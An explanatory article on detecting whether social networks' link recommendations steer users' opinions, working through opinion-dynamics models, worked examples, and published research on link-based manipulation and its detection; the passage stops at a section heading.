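# Detecting whether a social network's link recommendations are steering users' opinions

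## Recommended links, opinions and the meaning of steering

Link recommendation is a social network feature that suggests people to befriend or accounts to follow. Facebook has "People You May Know", Twitter (now X) launched "Who to Follow" in 2010, and most other large networks have something similar. These suggestions account for a sizeable part of the networks' growth. In the mid-2010s, more than one-eighth of all new connections on Twitter came directly from the recommender, according to *The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter*.

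Users get much of what they read from their contacts, so whoever chooses which contacts to recommend has some influence over the views each user sees. Steering is a shift that recommended links cause in a population's opinions, measured against what a different recommender would have produced. It is difficult to detect, mainly because people also seek out like-minded company and influence one another without recommendations, and the resulting network can look much the same with or without steering.

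### How a link recommender works

A network with hundreds of millions of users has too many possible pairs to examine one by one, so the platform chooses its recommendations in stages. It first gathers candidates. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a public description from December 2024, gives friends of friends and fellow group members as examples. A model then scores each candidate, a filter removes profiles that may break the site's rules, and the highest scorers appear first on the screen. Developers consulted for *Prefer2SD* (2025), a study of friend suggestions in games, described narrowing millions of possible matches to hundreds, then to tens, and finally showing the player fewer than ten.

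Friends of friends are good candidates to recommend for two reasons. People who share a contact often become contacts themselves, which sociologists call triadic closure. People also tend to link up with others who resemble them, which is called homophily. Twitter's engineers built on both tendencies in "Who to Follow". *WTF*, a 2013 account of the system by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, describes one algorithm that counted how many of the accounts a user followed also followed the candidate, and another that looked for people who would close a triangle. The standard version blended about 20 such algorithms. Because of homophily, a system that suggests only friends of friends will tend to suggest people with similar politics, even if it knows nothing about anyone's politics.

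The score usually predicts whether the user will take up the suggestion. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a model trained on a log of past suggestions at VK, the Russian social network. A suggestion counted as a success if the user added the friend and as a failure if the user ignored or hid it. Meta predicts both whether a user will send a request and whether the other person will accept. Some platforms also consider what the user does after following. X's *Account Recommendations* describes ranking accounts by the chance that a user will follow and engage positively with them. Gupta and colleagues had already found the follow-through rate alone (follows divided by suggestions shown) inadequate because some follows matter much more than others, so they added a measure of how much the user later interacted with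 the new account. None of these descriptions lists a user's opinions among the inputs, though follows and likes reveal a good deal about them.

### Links and feeds

Feed ranking, which is separate from link recommendation, determines which posts a user sees and in what order. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, using a simulation whose users are language models. Edge recommendation, their term for link recommendation, adds connections to the network, while content-exposure recommendation shows a post to additional people without changing the network.

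On real platforms, friend recommendations and feed ranking affect each other. The ranker in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* starts with posts by a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, narrows them to about 500 and orders those. Accepting a friend suggestion therefore adds another person's posts to the pool, and the ranker determines how many of them the user sees. VK's friend recommender doesn't rank the feed, but when Utushkin and colleagues tested their new version, friend additions from recommendations rose by 16% and time spent in the feed rose by 0.28%. They attribute the increase in feed time to the added friends, who gave users more to read.

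X mixes the two more thoroughly. In an older release of its code, X said that about half of posts came from followed accounts, and the service that suggested accounts also supplied posts by those accounts. In the feed code that X updated in May 2026, one model ranks posts from followed and unfollowed accounts together and predicts, among other things, whether the reader will follow the author, so the feed is partly a link recommender itself. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) analyzes feeds and likewise attributes a post's visibility to the interaction of recommender and network rather than to either alone. If exposure changes after links change, an analyst has to check that the ranker did not change in the same weeks.

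### Opinions as numbers

To measure a shift, researchers place each user's opinion on a scale, for example from 0 (wholly against a proposal) to 1 (wholly for it). The opinion distribution is how all users are spread along that scale, including their average, their variance and any clusters they form. Two populations can have the same average and variance but different clusters. For example, a population split evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 matches a bell-shaped one centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 on both measures, but only the split population has two camps. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes polarization as a distribution with several peaks, meaning separate camps, but most of the mathematical work measures only how widely opinions are spread.

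Models of how opinions travel along links mostly descend from one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each user repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of all users' opinions at step t, and W is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that user i gives to user j's opinion. The entry is zero if i pays no attention to j, and every row adds up to 1. A new link turns a zero into a positive number, so other weights in that row have to shrink to keep the sum at 1.

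In a network of three users, Ana and Cleo both know Ben but not each other. Ana and Ben start with opinion 0 and Cleo with 1, and at each step everyone averages their own opinion with their contacts', weighting all of them equally. After one step Ana is at (0 + 0)/2 = 0, Ben at (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3 and Cleo at (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. With further steps, all three converge to a consensus value of 2/7, or about 0.286. Every connected DeGroot network reaches a consensus unless its opinions oscillate forever. Each user's starting opinion has a fixed share in the consensus value, called the user's influence weight (eigenvector centrality). Ben's weight is 3/7, because two people listen to him, and the others have 2/7 each. The starting opinions averaged 1/3, so the shape of the network alone has pulled the average down. Different links would change the influence weights and therefore the consensus value.

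Real populations seldom agree completely. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen therefore gave each user an anchor: a fixed innate opinion, s_i for user i, alongside the expressed opinion z_i that the user shows to others. In the undirected version, where influence along a link is equally strong both ways, each step is

z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij)

where w_ij is the strength of the link between i and j, and the sums run over i's contacts. If every link has strength 1 and expressed opinions start out equal to innate ones, the first step gives the three friends the same numbers as before. The second does not. Cleo now averages Ben's 1/3 with her innate 1, where the DeGroot rule would use her latest opinion of 1/2, and she arrives at 2/3 instead of 5/12.

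| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| After one step, both models | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.278 |
| DeGroot, after two steps | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.287 |
| DeGroot, final | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, after two steps | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, final | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.333 |

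The final Friedkin–Johnsen opinions are z = (I+L)^(-1)s, where z lists the expressed opinions, s lists the innate opinions, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. L is the graph Laplacian, with each user's total link strength on the diagonal and −w_ij everywhere else. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the rows of I+L are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 3, −1) and (0, −1, 2).

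Two measures are often used with this model. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) defines polarization as the sum over all users of (z_i − average)², and disagreement as the sum over all links of w_ij(z_i − z_j)². The three friends end with a polarization of 0.135 and a disagreement of 0.156. Without links, their disagreement would be zero and their polarization 0.667. A network can therefore have little disagreement between linked users and still be highly polarized as a whole, so a recommender that links only like-minded users may look harmless to each of them.

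Musco and colleagues also show that innate and expressed opinions always have the same total, as in the table's last row. Links in the undirected Friedkin–Johnsen model can therefore change the spread of opinions but not the final average, so a test that measured only the average would miss any steering. In the DeGroot model, links can change the average too. The Friedkin–Johnsen result also fails for one-way follows, like those on X, because the proof requires links that work equally in both directions. What an investigator should look for depends on which model is more accurate, and there is little evidence on that. In *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022) call Friedkin–Johnsen one of the few opinion models that researchers have validated on people, and that validation was in small and medium-sized groups.

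### From a suggestion to a shift in opinion

To show that link recommendations steer opinions, an analyst has to establish that the platform suggested links, users accepted them, the new links changed what those users saw, and this changed their opinions. The analyst also has to show that enough of these changes went in the same direction to shift the overall distribution of opinions.

Any of these steps can fail. Many users ignore suggestions, but simulations often leave this out. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, for example, assume that users accept every one. An accepted link may be one that the two people would have formed anyway, in which case the recommender changed only when it formed. A new contact may post rarely, or the feed ranker may rank their posts low. The chain can also skip a step on X, where the feed may show a suggested account's posts to someone who never follows it.

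The step from exposure to opinion is the hardest to observe. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), a study of VK, reports an association between likes and the activity of friends of friends. This could reflect social influence, but it could equally mean that VK's software showed the post to more people once those friends of friends became active. A like is also weak evidence of what somebody believes. At the last step, individual changes can cancel out. If one user moves from 0.4 to 0.6 while another moves from 0.6 to 0.4, both have changed their minds but the distribution of opinions is unchanged.

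### Side effect, engagement or aim

Steering in this sense says nothing about motive, and a shift can come about in three ways.

Steering may be an unintended side effect of a simple recommendation rule. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) simulated a Friedkin–Johnsen network with a rule that suggested friends of friends without referring to opinions. Users had a confirmation bias, a preference for views like their own. Polarization rose noticeably only when the suggestions and the bias were both present.

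It may also follow from the pursuit of engagement. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a news recommender designed to maximize clicks. They found that it favoured the emergence of more extreme opinions, and that this effect was stronger when the recommender was better at getting clicks. Their model concerns articles, but Musco and colleagues expect that a link recommender that learns from user behaviour to raise revenue may similarly build echo chambers. Such a system exploits users' opinions insofar as they predict clicks, but changing those opinions is not itself part of its objective.

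Targeted steering is narrower. The platform chooses links because of the opinion shift they produce, and would choose others if these had no effect on opinion. The aim need not be sinister, since an operator who picked links to reduce polarization would also be doing targeted steering. Targeted steering is hard to prove because any of the three processes can produce the same list of suggestions.

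### Compared with what?

Any claim that a recommender shifted opinions depends on a baseline for comparison. If M is a feature of the opinion distribution, such as its variance, then the steering is M under the actual recommender minus M under a baseline recommender. Suppose polarization on a platform is 0.30, but would have been 0.25 with random suggestions and 0.35 with plain friend-of-friend suggestions. The recommender then raised polarization by 0.05 relative to random suggestions and lowered it by 0.05 relative to friend-of-friend suggestions.

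The natural baseline seems to be no recommendations at all, which simulations use freely but real platforms can rarely provide. Years of earlier suggestions have already shaped the network, so switching the feature off today does not bring back the network that would have grown without it. Users would also still find contacts through search, uploaded address books and the feed, which are partly algorithmic themselves. Platforms have a commercial reason not to try, because Gupta and colleagues stress that newcomers who fail to find a community quickly are unlikely to return. An experiment that drives people off the site also changes whose opinions can be measured. Companies usually test a new ranker against the old one instead. VK's 16% comes from such a comparison, so it doesn't measure how many friendships the recommender creates overall.

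Other baselines are easier to get. For feeds, auditors often use the reverse-chronological version, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does for X. For links, X offers non-personalized account suggestions to users in the European Union, and Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* describes a similar option. These baselines are useful but not neutral, because even a list that is the same for everybody puts some accounts ahead of others.

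The baseline also has to specify how users behave. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared automated accounts that copied real people's viewing with accounts that switched to following only the recommendations. It attributed to the recommender only the difference between them. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material. Researchers in earlier audits had recorded biased recommendations and concluded that the recommender was at least partly to blame. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) addressed such conflicting findings by simulating both users who blindly accept recommendations and users who follow their own tastes, because audits tend to resemble the first group and studies of real viewing records the second. The same issue arises in link recommendation when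 an audit account accepts every suggestion.

Once a baseline is fixed, the evidence can be sorted by whether it bears on a change in the network caused by the recommender, a change in opinions caused by the new network, or the platform's intent to change opinions. Evidence for one does not establish the others. A platform's own logs may show that the recommender changed the network, but they record who followed whom, not what users think. A well-run experiment could establish that opinions moved without revealing whether this was intended. An internal plan to shift opinion would show intent even if the plan had failed.

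## Models of a platform that picks links to move opinion

A platform that wanted to shift opinion through friend suggestions alone would need to know how much each possible link would move it. Amelkin and Singh (2017), in *Disabling External Influence in Social Networks via Edge Recommendation*, worked this out for the DeGroot model. There, starting opinions and influence weights combine as follows:

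consensus value = π_1 x_1 + π_2 x_2 + … + π_n x_n

Here x_j is user j's starting opinion and π_j is j's influence weight. A platform can't easily change the starting opinions, but it can change the weights by adding links. Amelkin and Singh treat the consensus value as a point towards which the network pulls everyone, though they don't expect real populations to agree completely.

### What one link is worth

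Suppose user r starts following user c and gives c's opinion a weight of θ. All of r's other weights, including the one on r's own view, are then multiplied by 1 − θ. Amelkin and Singh work out how this changes every user's influence by using the mean first passage time, a quantity from the theory of random walks.

A random walker starts at user i. At each step, it moves to another user or stays put, with probabilities equal to the weights the current user gives to other users' opinions and their own. The walker traces opinions back towards their origins, from i to someone i listens to, then to someone that person listens to. The mean first passage time m_ij is the average number of steps the walker takes to first reach j. A small m_ij means that j's views have a short or heavily weighted route to i. The average time to return to the starting point, m_ii, is 1/π_i, so the walker returns soonest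 to the most influential users. In the three-person network of Ana, Ben and Cleo, where Ben is the go-between, a walker returns to Ben every 7/3 steps on average and to Ana every 7/2 steps.

After r follows c, user j's influence weight becomes

π̃_j = π_j [1 − θ(m_cj − m_rj + 1) / (m_rr + θ(m_cr − m_rr + 1))]

where m_cj counts as zero if j is c. Multiplying each user's loss of influence by that user's opinion and adding up the results gives the link's score, the amount by which the consensus value falls:

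f(r,c) = θ Σ_j π_j(m_cj − m_rj + 1)x_j / (m_rr + θ(m_cr − m_rr + 1))

A negative score means that the consensus value rises. The published score mistakenly has m_rc in the denominator instead of m_cr. The score follows by substitution from the influence formula, which has m_cr.

The example of Ana, Ben and Cleo can serve as a check on the formula. Cleo holds opinion 1, the other two hold 0, and the consensus value is 2/7, or 0.286. Suppose Ana starts following Cleo and gives her a weight of 1/4. The walker needs 7 steps on average to get from Cleo to Ana, so the denominator is 3.5 + 0.25 × (7 − 3.5 + 1) = 4.625. Ana's influence weight falls from 0.286 to 0.216, Ben's falls from 0.429 to 0.405, and Cleo's rises from 0.286 to 0.378. Since only Cleo's opinion differs from zero, the consensus value equals her influence weight, so the opinion all three eventually hold rises by 0.093 to 0.378.

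The denominator also makes the score depend on how influential user r is. If r has little influence, m_rr is very large and the score is close to zero whomever r follows, because what r reads affects other people only insofar as they listen to r. The most valuable suggestions are therefore those shown to highly central users, who pass on part of whatever they start reading. A platform could also recommend a favoured account to thousands of obscure users, but each of those links would do very little by itself.

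### Undoing an attack, or mounting one

Amelkin and Singh use link recommendations as a defense. They imagine an outsider, such as a marketing firm, who changes some users' opinions to raise the consensus value. The platform notices the attack and knows everyone's opinions before and after it. It can't change the opinions back, so it recommends links that take influence away from users with high opinion values. The problem, called DIVER, is to choose k new links that bring the consensus value as close as possible to what it was before the attack.

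DIVER is NP-hard, so no method can solve every large case efficiently unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Amelkin and Singh prove this by showing that anyone who could solve DIVER could also solve the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. They build a network in which everybody is linked except for certain pairs, and both members of a pair hold the same opinion. Linking a pair adds that opinion to a running total. Reaching the original consensus value with k links then means finding k numbers on the list with the right sum.

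To save computation, Amelkin and Singh's practical method considers only the most central users as recipients of suggestions and estimates the passage times from one long random walk through the network. It then scores the candidate links and picks the best. When a few accounts hold most of the influence, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. In a first experiment, on networks of 250 users, they set the opinions of 16 randomly chosen users to 1. With exact scores, adding 85 links restored the consensus value. With scores estimated from a fifth of the users, the method reached its limit of 180 links with the consensus value still about 10% off.

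Amelkin and Singh (2019), in *Fighting Opinion Control in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, ran larger tests on three artificial and three real networks, including part of Facebook with 4,039 users and the trust network of the review site Epinions with about 32,000. In all but the smallest network, the attack set the opinions of a random tenth of users to 1. Because opinions had averaged 0.5, such an attack raises the consensus value by about 0.05 on average. On networks with a few dominant accounts, 20 to 60 links were enough to undo the attack, and 60 is about 0.03% of the links in the Facebook network. On a random network without dominant accounts, every method did badly because no single link had much effect. Link recommendations therefore offer the most leverage on platforms with celebrities, which include most of the large ones.

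A simpler rule in the same tests used only the influence weights and opinions of the two people it would link. It did about as well for a round or two, then fell behind because it did not account for how the first links had changed the paths along which opinions spread. To steer opinions well over many links, a platform would therefore need information about the whole network, which it has.

The score is the same whether or not the platform is defending its users. A platform could raise the consensus value by recommending the links with the most negative scores, or reach a chosen value by putting that value into DIVER in place of the original one. Amelkin and Singh acknowledge this in both papers and call for work on detecting when a platform does it. Even the defensive use steers opinions toward a target, unlike recommending links only to increase engagement.

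### A ring of six

Six users form a ring, and each is friends with the neighbour on either side. Each user gives half the weight to their own opinion and splits the other half equally among their friends. Users 1 and 4, opposite each other, hold opinion 1, and the other four hold opinion 0.

When friendships are mutual and people treat their friends equally, as here, a user's influence weight is their number of friends divided by the sum of everyone's friend counts. Each of the six users has 2 friends, so the sum is 12. Users 1 and 4 together have 4/12 of the influence, so the consensus value is 0.333.

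If the platform introduces users 1 and 4 to each other, they have three friends each, the total rises to 14, and the consensus value rises to 6/14, or 0.429. If it introduces users 2 and 5 instead, the total is also 14, but users 1 and 4 still have two friends each, so the consensus value drops to 4/14, or 0.286. Adding one friendship therefore raises the consensus value by 0.095 or lowers it by 0.048, although nobody's starting opinion has changed and both introductions connect users who already agreed.

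There are nine possible new friendships in the ring. One raises the consensus value to 0.429, four raise it to 0.357, and four lower it to 0.286. None leaves it at 0.333, so any single link the platform suggests has some effect. The nine results average exactly 0.333, so a platform that picked at random would favour neither side in the long run. If the platform always suggested linking users 1 and 4, the consensus value would be consistently above this random baseline.

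### When the average cannot move

In the undirected Friedkin–Johnsen model, by contrast, no added link can change the average opinion. Chen and Rácz (2020) give a short proof in *Network disruption*, a study of attacks on social networks.

In the formula for the final opinions, z = (I+L)^(-1)s, each row of the Laplacian L adds up to zero because the user's total link strength cancels the separate links. So L**1** = 0, where **1** is a column of ones, and therefore (I+L)**1** = **1**. Multiplying both sides by the inverse gives (I+L)^(-1)**1** = **1**, which means that each row of the inverse adds up to 1. Because links are mutual, the inverse is symmetric, and its columns also add up to 1. Each innate opinion is therefore fully divided among the users, so the final opinions have the same total as the innate ones.

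In everyday terms, a friendship pulls both people's opinions towards each other with equal force. One gains what the other loses, even after the effects have spread through the rest of the network.

The ring shows how much depends on the choice of model. The Friedkin–Johnsen columns below use links of strength 1.

| Link added | DeGroot consensus value | Friedkin–Johnsen average | Friedkin–Johnsen polarization |
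|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.357 | 0.333 | 0.072 |

The links that were so effective under DeGroot have no effect here. Users 1 and 4 already express the same opinion, 0.5, so linking them changes nothing, and the same is true of users 2 and 5, who both express 0.25. Users 1 and 3 express different opinions, so linking them brings the group's opinions closer together.

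The kind of steering that is possible therefore depends on the assumed model, because Friedkin–Johnsen anchors users to their innate opinions and DeGroot does not. Under DeGroot, starting opinions gradually fade and the network alone determines whose survive, while under Friedkin–Johnsen every innate opinion keeps acting indefinitely with the same total force.

### Majorities and people who never budge

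A fixed average offers limited protection, because new links can still move the median. In the ring, linking users 1 and 3 moves the median expressed opinion from 0.25 to 0.277 without changing the average. Vote outcomes depend on the median, because it shows which side of a threshold most people are on.

*Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) studies how many links a platform would need to push the median across such a threshold. Its model uses one-way follows, so the average can move too. In this version of Friedkin–Johnsen, each user has a susceptibility between 0 and 1, which is the share of their expressed opinion that comes from the accounts they follow rather than from their innate view. All followed accounts count equally, so a new follow reduces the influence of the existing ones.

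Finding the smallest set of links that flips the majority is again NP-hard, even if all innate opinions are 0 or 1 and everyone is equally susceptible. Biondi and colleagues tried several approximate methods. One concentrates on users near the threshold, because moving someone from 0.48 to 0.52 counts toward changing the majority, unlike a larger move from 0.1 to 0.3. On the real networks they tested, their methods reversed the majority by increasing the number of links by at most 27%. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, an increase of about 11% was enough, while none of the methods they tried that altered users instead of links reached the target.

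These numbers are large compared with the few dozen links in the DIVER tests, though the tasks differ, because changing which side has a majority can take a much larger shift than undoing a small attack. They are also large for a recommender to add. If recommendations supply about one-eighth of new connections, as they did on Twitter, using them to add 11% more links would take as long as the whole network takes to grow by almost 90%, even if every accepted suggestion served the platform's aim. A platform could do that over years, but hardly in the weeks before a vote.

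The average can also move if some people never change their minds. In *Maximizing Influence of Leaders in Social Networks* (2021), leaders hold fixed opinions of 0 or 1, and they pull followers to final opinions that don't depend on what the followers thought at first. Any new link between a follower and a leader whose opinion is 1 raises the followers' total opinion, although the gain is small if that follower is already close to 1. A platform whose users resemble this model could move the average just by recommending leaders who hold the opinion it favors. News outlets, parties and paid campaigners behave rather like these leaders, since they seldom change their position after reading their followers' posts.

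### Controlling an election

Averaging models treat opinions as numbers that drift, while research on election control models news that passes from person to person and voters who pick a candidate. In *Election Manipulation on Social Networks*, Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues (2019) gave each voter a score for each candidate. Certain users send messages for or against candidates, and a message passes along each link with a given probability. A voter who receives good news about a candidate raises that candidate's score, then votes for whoever scores highest. The manipulator tries to increase one candidate's margin of victory by adding links or, in a separate version of the problem, by removing them. Castiglioni and colleagues mention friend suggestions as one way to add links.

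The manipulator's problem is easy when there are two candidates and every message carries the same single piece of news about one of them. With no limit on the number of links, the manipulator should add every possible link if the news helps the favoured candidate and remove every link if it hurts.

With three candidates the problem becomes computationally hard. Suppose the circulating news favours candidate C, and the manipulator supports A against B. The news helps if it draws voters away from B, but it can also draw them away from A. The manipulator has to get the news to B's supporters through as few of A's supporters as possible. Choosing those go-betweens is a form of set cover, the well-known hard problem of covering a set of items with as few groups as possible. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximate solution of any quality in the worst case. This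 holds even with an unlimited number of links, which Castiglioni and colleagues regard as the right assumption when the manipulator is the platform itself. It also holds when the manipulator already knows the best solution for a previous, nearly identical election.

They overstate their results in calling them "positive for the democracy" on the grounds that a manipulator is unlikely to succeed. A worst-case result shows that every fast method fails on some networks, but not that real networks are among them. A platform also doesn't need the best possible list of links when a merely good one would swing a close election. DIVER is NP-hard too, yet a simple shortcut solved it well on several networks.

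Corò, D'Angelo and Velaj (2019) studied a narrower problem in *Recommending links to control elections via social influence*. Their manipulator adds a fixed number of links to a chosen subset of voters, whose influence then changes what others think of one target candidate. They found a fast algorithm that always achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible result, and in their experiments a few new links were enough to maximize the candidate's chances. This is much less comforting than the result above, but the two papers don't contradict each other because the manipulator's tasks differ. Together they suggest that it is feasible to promote one candidate with one message, but difficult when there are several candidates and mixed news.

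### Choosing who sees whom

In all these models, people absorb what they receive rather passively. In *Platform-Induced Coordination*, Chitiva and Hernández (2026) let users reason about what they see and about one another. The platform in their model aims to bring collective action, the sum of what all users do, to a target level. This action could be turnout at a protest or activity in an election campaign. The platform cannot write or alter posts and only chooses which users see whose posts, so a link could stand for a follow or for a place in X's "For you" feed.

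The model has two types of user, one inclined to a higher level of action than the other, and each user's post tends to match their type. Users want to act in line with their own type and the general mood, defined as the sum of all posts, but they also want to do roughly what others do. A post is therefore evidence of both the mood and how its author is likely to act. The platform knows everyone's type when it picks the links, but not what they will post.

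Chitiva and Hernández prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium and give a formula for it. When a user estimates the mood, a post s that r other people can see enters the estimate as

[α(n − 1 − r)E(s) + (1 − α)(n − 1)s] / (n − 1 − αr)

where n is the number of users, E(s) is what people would have expected the post to be, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much users care about matching others. With four users and α = 0.5, the actual post gets a weight of 0.5 if nobody else sees it, 0.6 if one other person does, 0.75 with two and 1 with all three. The expected post gets the remainder. Users see how many people a post has reached, and they rely more on a widely seen one because they know that others are reacting to it too.

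To push collective action as high as possible, the platform shows high-type users' posts to everyone and hides low-type users' posts from everyone but their authors. To push it as low as possible, the platform does the reverse. All other networks produce expected levels of action between these two extremes. Because the platform doesn't know what people will post, it can control only the expected level, and the actual level may differ from the target.

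Total expected action in the model depends only on how many readers each post has, not on who they are. Two platforms could therefore show users quite different sets of people and have the same collective effect, so an unusual pattern of who sees whom is not enough to establish what a platform is aiming at. Separation of the two camps is also a poor guide to a platform's aim. Chitiva and Hernández show that the spread of actions isn't always widest when each type sees only its own side. For some settings of the model, it is wider when each type sees only the other side.

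Chitiva and Hernández's result depends on users not working out how the platform selects what they see. A user who realized that the feed was hiding low-type users could correct for it, and they say that their equilibrium would then no longer apply. The assumption that users won't notice may be reasonable for most people most of the time, but the result's dependence on it suggests that publicity about steering could weaken the effect.

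### How far the assumptions hold

DIVER requires the platform to know every user's opinion as a number, before and after the attack. Real platforms have to infer opinions from follows, likes and posts, and many users reveal little. But steering may not need such detail. The platform in Chitiva and Hernández's model needs to know only which of two camps each user belongs to. Chen and Rácz studied attackers who take over accounts, and found that simple rules, such as picking users with middling opinions and setting their opinions to an extreme, could raise polarization considerably. These attackers change opinions rather than links, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a platform can achieve much with rough knowledge of opinions. Errors would make the steering somewhat less efficient, and would matter most for the few central users on whom DIVER's method relies.

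The assumption that people accept the links they are offered is weaker. Biondi and colleagues assume it outright. Amelkin and Singh also assume it in their main analysis but note that acceptance probabilities could be added. If users accepted one suggestion in ten, adding 60 links would require about 600 suggestions, all shown to a small group of prominent accounts. The links that would move opinion most may also be among the least likely to be accepted. Lowering the consensus value often means getting influential people to follow others who disagree with them, and homophily makes them less likely to do so. Amelkin and Singh propose restricting candidates to friends of friends, which would raise acceptance but leave fewer powerful links to choose from.

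Users who accept a link may still give the new contact's opinions little weight. Only the user and the feed ranker control this weight, θ, which DIVER treats as known. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models people who discount views far from their own. The recommendations in this model are opinions rather than links, on a scale from −1 to 1, and their influence falls smoothly with distance. With a moderately high sensitivity to distance (4 in the paper's units), recommending 0.5 to everyone brings the whole population to 0.5 from any starting point. If the platform recommends 0.9 instead, a population that starts at 0 gets stuck at about 0.05, because the recommendation is too far from people's views to have much influence. A more aggressive campaign can thus achieve less than a mild one. The paper also shows that a platform could avoid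 this problem by tailoring recommendations to each person and changing them over time. For links, the equivalent would be to suggest people whose opinions are only slightly closer to the platform's target than the user's own, which would also look much more like ordinary friend suggestions.

Finally, these models leave out outside influences such as news. In DIVER, only the starting opinions and the links determine where people end up, and in Friedkin–Johnsen the innate opinions never change. Real users also watch television, talk to their families and live through events. In the ring, linking users 1 and 4 raised the consensus value by 0.095. If user 2 then read an article and moved from 0 to 0.5, the consensus would rise by another 0.071, three-quarters as much. One article that reached all six users could easily outweigh the link. A platform can still steer opinion when there is news,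 because the new influence weights would also apply to opinions formed after the article. But a shift of the size the model predicts could have come from somewhere else, and a platform could steer successfully while opinion moved the other way.

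## Models of recommenders that have no opinion goal

A link recommender can change users' opinions even if it wasn't designed to. Engineers design most link recommenders to make suggestions that users will accept, and in simulations the side effects on opinion range from extreme polarization to slightly more agreement. Anyone trying to detect targeted steering has to know this range, because steering only stands out if its effects fall outside it.

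### Less disagreement, more polarization

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, modelled the "filter bubble", the writer Eli Pariser's idea that platforms drive people apart by showing them what they already agree with. They added a network administrator to the undirected Friedkin–Johnsen model. The administrator tries to minimize disagreement between linked users so that they see agreeable material, but it has no preference about the opinions themselves.

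The model runs in rounds. Users' expressed opinions settle, and then the administrator, holding these opinions fixed, changes the strengths of the links to minimize disagreement. Expressed opinions settle again on the altered network, with users' innate opinions unchanged, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes. A change in strength could mean that the feed shows more of one friend's posts and fewer of another's. Raising a strength from zero adds a new link.

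With no limits, the administrator would simply cut every link. Chitra and Musco therefore require each user's total link strength to stay the same, so whatever one contact loses, another must gain. They also require the new table of link strengths, W, to stay close to the original table, W₀:

‖W − W₀‖ < ε‖W₀‖

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ε sets the administrator's budget. Because the entries are squared, many small changes use less of the budget than a few big ones with the same total. Even a modest-sounding budget of ε = 0.5 allows a lot of rearranging. If all links start out equally strong, the administrator can move one link in eight to a new pair of users or, in a large, sparse network, take nearly half the strength of every link and spread it thinly over many new pairs.

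Chitra and Musco tried this on two real networks, one of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election and one of 556 users of Reddit's politics forum. They estimated opinions from the wording of posts. With ε = 0.5, polarization rose about 60-fold on Twitter and about 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement also rose for any ε below 0.7, even though the administrator was trying to reduce it. Each adjustment reduced disagreement at first, but users' opinions then moved further apart.

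The multiples make the change sound larger than it was. On the −1 to 1 scale used here, polarization cannot exceed the number of users, and it reaches that level only when half of them are at each extreme. Polarization could therefore rise 700-fold only if the Reddit users' opinions started with a standard deviation below 0.04, which is almost complete agreement.

### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco call such a starting point a fragile consensus, and they explain it with an idealized network of two equal groups. Everyone in one group has an innate opinion of 1, and everyone in the other has −1. Suppose each user has d friends in their own group and c in the other. By symmetry, the first group ends up at some opinion z and the second at −z. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule then gives

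z = (1 + dz − cz) / (1 + d + c)

which simplifies to z = 1/(1 + 2c). The number of friends in one's own group drops out, because people who already agree don't change each other's minds. Only friendships between the groups matter:

| Friends in the other group | Expressed opinions | Polarization per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.048 | 0.002 |
| 5 | ±0.091 | 0.008 |
| 2 | ±0.200 | 0.040 |
| 1 | ±0.333 | 0.111 |
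| 0 | ±1 | 1 |

When people go from ten friends in the other camp to one, polarization becomes 49 times as high, although someone with a hundred friends might hardly notice the loss. Chitra and Musco prove that random networks of this type behave the same way, up to a constant factor. A recommender could thus greatly increase polarization by suggesting slightly fewer of the already scarce links between camps, even if no one intended it.

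They remedy this with a small change to the administrator's objective, adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared link strengths. For a fixed total strength, this sum is smallest when strength is spread evenly, so the administrator now makes small changes to many links instead of large changes to a few. Polarization then rose by at most 4%, whatever the budget, and disagreement by at most 5%. Two recommenders that both try to reduce disagreement among the same users can therefore have very different effects on polarization because of a penalty that doesn't involve opinions.

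### Adding links without weakening others

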